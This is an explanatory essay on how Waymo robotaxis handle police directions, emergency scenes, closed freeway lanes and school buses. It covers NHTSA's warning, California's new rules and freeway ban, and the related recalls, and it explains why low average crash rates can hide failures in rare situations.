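Prioritising legal compliance assumes that a vehicle can determine what the law requires. It can usually do so from signs, traffic lights and its map, but an officer's raised hand, a siren or a row of cones can change the requirements within seconds. Robotaxis in American cities now encounter such changes often enough to show how well this approach works when the ordinary rules stop applying.

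### Whose instruction counts

Under the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which most European countries have joined, directions from an authorised official override traffic lights, signs, road markings and general traffic rules. The United States is not a party, but its state laws are similar. For example, section 21462 of California's Vehicle Code requires drivers to obey a traffic signal unless a police or traffic officer directs otherwise or they have to disregard it to avoid a collision. German law also puts police directions above every other traffic rule, but drivers still have a duty of care, so a car that an officer waves forward must wait if a pedestrian is in front of it.

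A vehicle that crosses on red because an officer waves it through is obeying the law, and a rule that puts legal compliance first, properly applied, requires it to cross. Developers can write this exception into the software, as they can the exceptions for solid lines, but the vehicle also has to recognise when it applies.

| Situation | What drivers must do | What the software must recognise |
|---|---|---|
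| An officer directs traffic at a junction | Obey the officer, whatever the lights show | Who has authority, which vehicles a gesture is meant for, and that an order lasts until the officer changes it |
| An emergency vehicle approaches with its siren on | In California, pull over to the right, clear of any junction, and stop | Where the siren is coming from and where there is room to move aside |
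| Cones or patrol cars close a lane | Stay out of it | That the objects form a boundary, even if the map shows an open lane |
| Police slow every lane with a rolling roadblock | Stay behind the patrol cars | That a slow car weaving across the lanes is an order to hold back |
| A school bus stops with its red lights flashing | Stop, and wait until the lights go off | The lights and the stop arm, including from a side street |

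The correct response can also differ between countries. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to make way for an ambulance while complying with all traffic signs, so they should not cross a red light to let it through. German drivers must clear a path at once and may edge carefully over the stop line at a red light to do so.

Authority is hard to judge from a camera image. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what should happen if the person waving a car through a red light is not a police officer. One cautious policy is to stop for anyone who signals a stop but cross on red only for someone who clearly has authority. Stopping for anyone would make vehicles easy to obstruct. In 2023, activists immobilised some just by putting traffic cones on their hoods, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle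 Regulations* (2026).

### NHTSA's warning

In a letter of 8 July to developers of driverless vehicles, NHTSA (2026) described a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Over several months, vehicles had driven straight into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to recognise flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and cones. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wrote that emergency scenes are not rare or extreme "edge cases" and called the inability to deal with them a "functional insufficiency".

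Safety engineers use that term when a system is dangerous because its design is inadequate, even though nothing in it has broken. NHTSA applied it to emergency scenes, which put them among the hazards that a developer is expected to foresee. A company's vehicles can still encounter a particular fire or shooting that nobody imagined, but the company can no longer plausibly describe emergency scenes in general as unanticipated.

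Carrier Management noted that the agency identified no company or incident. Several incidents were already public or have since become so. *Officer.com*, which published *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*, also carried a video report of a Waymo vehicle blocking emergency vehicles during a deadly bar shooting in Texas. SlashGear's *California Bans Waymo From Freeways As Mishaps Stack Up* reports that another Waymo vehicle drove through an armed standoff. *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* (Leong, 2026) reports that first responders in San Francisco and Austin had told regulators that performance was "backsliding", particularly Waymo's. SlashGear mentions reports that Waymo had tuned its vehicles to drive more assertively, which may explain the reported decline.

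NHTSA called the companies to meetings before the end of July and threatened enforcement against those that did not fix significant problems. It has also begun work on performance standards for automated driving, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*. American law requires such standards to be objective, which in practice means that a test must give the same result each time. Such a test is harder to design for a vehicle's response to an officer's improvised gestures than for its brakes.

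### California's rules

California had adopted its own new rules on 28 April, and several took effect on 1 July. *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), requires companies to certify that their vehicles comply with traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. This puts safety above legal compliance but does not rank occupants against other people. D'Amato and colleagues proposed a stricter test, under which a vehicle may break a rule only if a collision is imminent. A company could read "enhance" as permission to break a rule for a slight gain in its passengers' safety, though it would have to defend that reading to the regulator.

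Autonomous vehicle companies must now respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds, under rules summarised in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The person who answers must also know what is going on around the vehicle. During the December 2025 power cut in San Francisco, dispatchers called Waymo 31 times, and one call stayed on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly.

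Emergency officials can send a company an electronic message that closes an area to its vehicles. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area, according to Plural Policy's digest of the underlying law. Under the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the official decides how long the closure lasts.

A digital closure removes much of the difficulty of recognising an emergency scene, because it puts a boundary on the vehicle's map and the vehicle does not have to interpret smoke or flares. But somebody has to send the closure first, and if that takes two minutes, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h covers about 1.3 km in that time. The first robotaxi to reach a crash or a shooting will often arrive before the message, so it must still be able to detect the scene by itself.

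The DMV also addresses directions that a heavy lorry may be unable to follow. Remote staff must obey a first responder who orders a detour. If the detour conflicts with the lorry's height, length or weight limits, the company must make sure that the lorry can park legally and that someone checks the route before the lorry continues.

Police can now issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless vehicle breaks a traffic rule. The officer leaves the notice in the vehicle, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believed the driving could have injured someone. According to the Assembly's briefing, the rules set no penalty and do not require the police to send the DMV a copy. The DMV therefore relies on the company to forward notices of its own violations.

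Companies must also report immobilisations, meaning stops in an active lane after which a person has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, on the spot or remotely. Each report includes the length of the stop, the speed limit, and whether the vehicle blocked an emergency crew, stood on rail tracks or stopped along with others from the same fleet. This comes much closer to a proper record of fallbacks than the UN's reporting proposals do. The main gap is that companies don't have to report a vehicle that blocks a junction for ten minutes and then drives on once a remote assistant has answered its query. Many of the 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that Waymo's fleet made during the power cut may have been of this kind.

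### Closed freeway lanes

The April rules also let the DMV restrict part of a company's service, such as certain roads or speeds. Previously, it could only suspend or revoke the whole permit. In November, the DMV used this new power to take Waymo off California's freeways after the company's second series of closed-lane incidents that year.

The Washington Times (2026) reported that the first series of incidents began in Phoenix, where Waymo robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs and into construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo paused freeway driving and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two causes, which may have acted together. The ADS could fail to recognise a construction zone, or it could enter one by "inappropriately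 prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

The second cause is a rare official acknowledgement that a vehicle's priorities were wrong, not just its perception. A planner that adds up weighted penalties will enter the closed lane whenever it scores the danger of merging into dense traffic above the penalty for driving through the cones. An absolute ban on closed lanes would prevent this, but a vehicle that reached the cones with no gap to merge into would have to stop there, as under Germany's rule, with fast traffic coming up behind. The vehicle needs to recognise the closure early enough to change lanes smoothly.

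Waymo's remedy, from 16 June, was a software update meant to keep vehicles out of construction zones and help them detect when they were already in one. *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026) dates the return to freeways to 25 June. Holt (2026), in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, reported the return only on 29 July, so the earlier date may refer to driving without public passengers.

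The update did not solve the problem. From 1 October to 6 November, eight robotaxis entered freeway lanes closed off by cones, patrol cars or construction vehicles, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 5 November, three vehicles drove into an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass a rolling roadblock. In this manoeuvre, Hogan explains, police cars put on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually so that a crew can clear debris or a crash further on. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that the footage shows an officer swerving in front of the robotaxi to slow it down. The Highway Patrol said that several officers had to block the robotaxi's path and that the agency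 had no communication with Waymo about the incident, according to *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (Freedom Bunker, 2026).

A rolling roadblock is a hard case for a vehicle that puts legal compliance first, because the lanes look open. Software that misidentified the patrol car as an ordinary slow vehicle could find a gap beside it, check the speed limit and wrongly classify the pass as lawful. Hogan was confused by his first rolling roadblock too, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. He thinks Waymo's vehicles are good enough at avoiding collisions that this one would probably not have hit anything. But workers who believe the road is empty may take less care, and they have no vehicle around them to absorb an impact.

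Waymo changed its ODD on 6 November to reduce its vehicles' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, another three of its vehicles drove into a coned-off work area, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Kröger and Brettin had suggested removing difficult stretches of road from the ODD. This works for a tunnel or a narrow bridge, but a road crew can close a lane overnight. A company that cannot reliably detect closures, or learn of them in advance, can dependably exclude them only by excluding freeways altogether.

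The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways on 11 November. Its spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, said that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles kept entering zones with workers and equipment in them, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. The restriction covers both driverless testing and passenger service, and has no end date. Potter reports that Waymo must show its vehicles can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before the DMV will lift it. The order became public on 17 November. Waymo confirmed that it had also suspended freeway driving in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

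On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall with NHTSA for 4,488 vehicles running its fifth- and sixth-generation systems because they may enter closed freeway lanes and continue at speed. Every vehicle had an interim remedy by 11 November. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes this remedy as a halt to all freeway trips. Waymo said on 20 November that it was still working on a permanent remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In late November, the California ban remained in force and Waymo was still testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel.

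The company stresses that none of the 11 autumn entries led to a collision or an injury. This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if each entry carried a 20 per cent chance of a collision, 11 independent entries would pass without one about 9 per cent of the time.

### Leaving a correct stop too soon

Waymo filed a second recall on the same day, for the same 4,488 vehicles, to address their behaviour at junctions where officers direct traffic by hand. It followed a crash on 8 May, in which a robotaxi recognised an officer's signal to stop and obeyed it. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and when the junction looked clear, the robotaxi set off without permission and collided with a car that came out from behind an obstruction. A crash report reproduced in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), probably of the same event, gives the location as Austin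 and the speed as 8 mph, and records property damage but no reported injuries.

According to Tiền Phong, Waymo found that its software did not fully retain the officer's instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's system had a similar weakness in 2018, when it discarded an object's history each time it reclassified the object. An order to stop has to last until the officer releases the vehicle. But the vehicle could wait indefinitely if the officer leaves without releasing it, so the software also needs evidence that manual control has ended, such as other traffic following the lights again or confirmation from a remote worker.

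The update for this defect began rolling out in mid-September and reached the whole fleet on 6 November. Waymo says it knows of no other collision linked to the defect.

Waymo's vehicles have broken the rule on stopping for school buses. American states require drivers to stop when a bus shows flashing red lights and to stay stopped until it turns them off. Developers have some excuse for errors involving an officer's improvised gestures, which are ambiguous, but much less here because the rule is written down and the signal is standardised.

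NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo robotaxi had come out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped school bus. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* recounts that Austin's school district then listed 19 illegal passes, including one in which a student who had just crossed in front of the vehicle was still in the road. Waymo filed a recall in December. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its vehicles would stop or begin to stop for a bus, then proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm. The report also mentions features that keep the vehicles from impeding priority vehicles, so a rule about making way may have conflicted with the duty to wait for the bus.

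Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said the company would keep analysing its vehicles' performance and making the necessary fixes. Waymo had already updated the software in November 2025, but the school district counted at least five more passes after Waymo told it about a fix. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into nearly 3,000 vehicles to determine whether the remedy had failed. The Straits Times reports that most of the violations happened after Waymo said the remedy was in place.

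The three priorities did not conflict in the Austin crash or the bus cases. Waiting was lawful and safer for everyone, and would have delayed the passengers by perhaps a minute. A developer could have ranked the law first, second or third and the vehicle would still have waited, provided the software kept applying the rule until the officer or the bus released it.

### How a low crash rate can hide these failures

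Waymo's overall crash record is still good. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports the best independent figure, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's finding that Waymo's robotaxis had 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. Waymo claims 95 per cent fewer serious crashes and 82 per cent fewer injury crashes over the miles it has driven without a person at the wheel, according to Potter. To calculate such figures, it compares the crashes it has to report with a benchmark for human drivers in the areas where it operates, adjusted for minor crashes that people do not report to the police. The result depends partly on that adjustment, and Waymo has an interest in the result.

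The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo vehicles in Los Angeles tripled last year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles was falling. The total matters to a city's police, but judging whether the driving is getting safer requires the rate. The 927 crashes that all automated-vehicle companies reported in the 12 months before June 2026 are therefore hard to interpret without the miles driven.

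A low average can coexist with dangerous behaviour in rare situations because the average weights each situation by how often it occurs. If situation $k$ makes up a share $f_k$ of all miles and has a crash rate of $\lambda_k$, the overall rate is

$$\lambda=\sum_k f_k\lambda_k$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that emergency scenes and closed lanes make up one mile in a thousand. Human drivers crash 4 times per million ordinary miles and 8 times per million miles in those situations. A robotaxi crashes 1.2 times per million ordinary miles but 80 times per million in the rare situations, ten times as often as people do. Its overall rate is $0.999\times1.2+0.001\times80\approx1.28$ per million miles, against about 4.00 for human drivers, so it still crashes 68 per cent less often.

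Crash statistics also leave out most of the failures described here. A robotaxi that makes an ambulance wait for three minutes adds nothing to the crash count, even if the patient dies. The count also excludes the 11 autumn entries into closed lanes and cases where a robotaxi passes a school bus without hitting a child.

Waymo called the November episodes "largely isolated incidents", and they were rare as a share of all trips. The company reports half a million trips a week, so 11 entries in 40 days is about one per 260,000 trips. But most trips never go near a closed freeway lane, so a regulator deciding whether to allow freeway driving needs the rate per closure, which can't be calculated from the trip total. The 11 entries would be 1% of closures if the fleet encountered 1,100 in those 40 days, and 10% if it encountered only 110.

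The DMV's response suits a fleet that drives well on average but fails in particular situations. Waymo kept its permit for surface streets and lost permission only for the roads where the failures recurred. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* notes that avoiding freeways changes the routes, length and price of trips. It also moves driving onto roads with more pedestrians.

Tsipursky wants the coming federal standards to test ordinary driving and exceptional situations together. Manufacturers would have to show what a vehicle does when its confidence drops and which actions a remote worker may authorise. Such tests could have caught the Austin defect, because an examiner can easily have a van pass between the vehicle and an officer. The examiner could vary how long the officer stays hidden, and require the vehicle to wait each time, to make it harder for developers to tune their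 software to a single scene.
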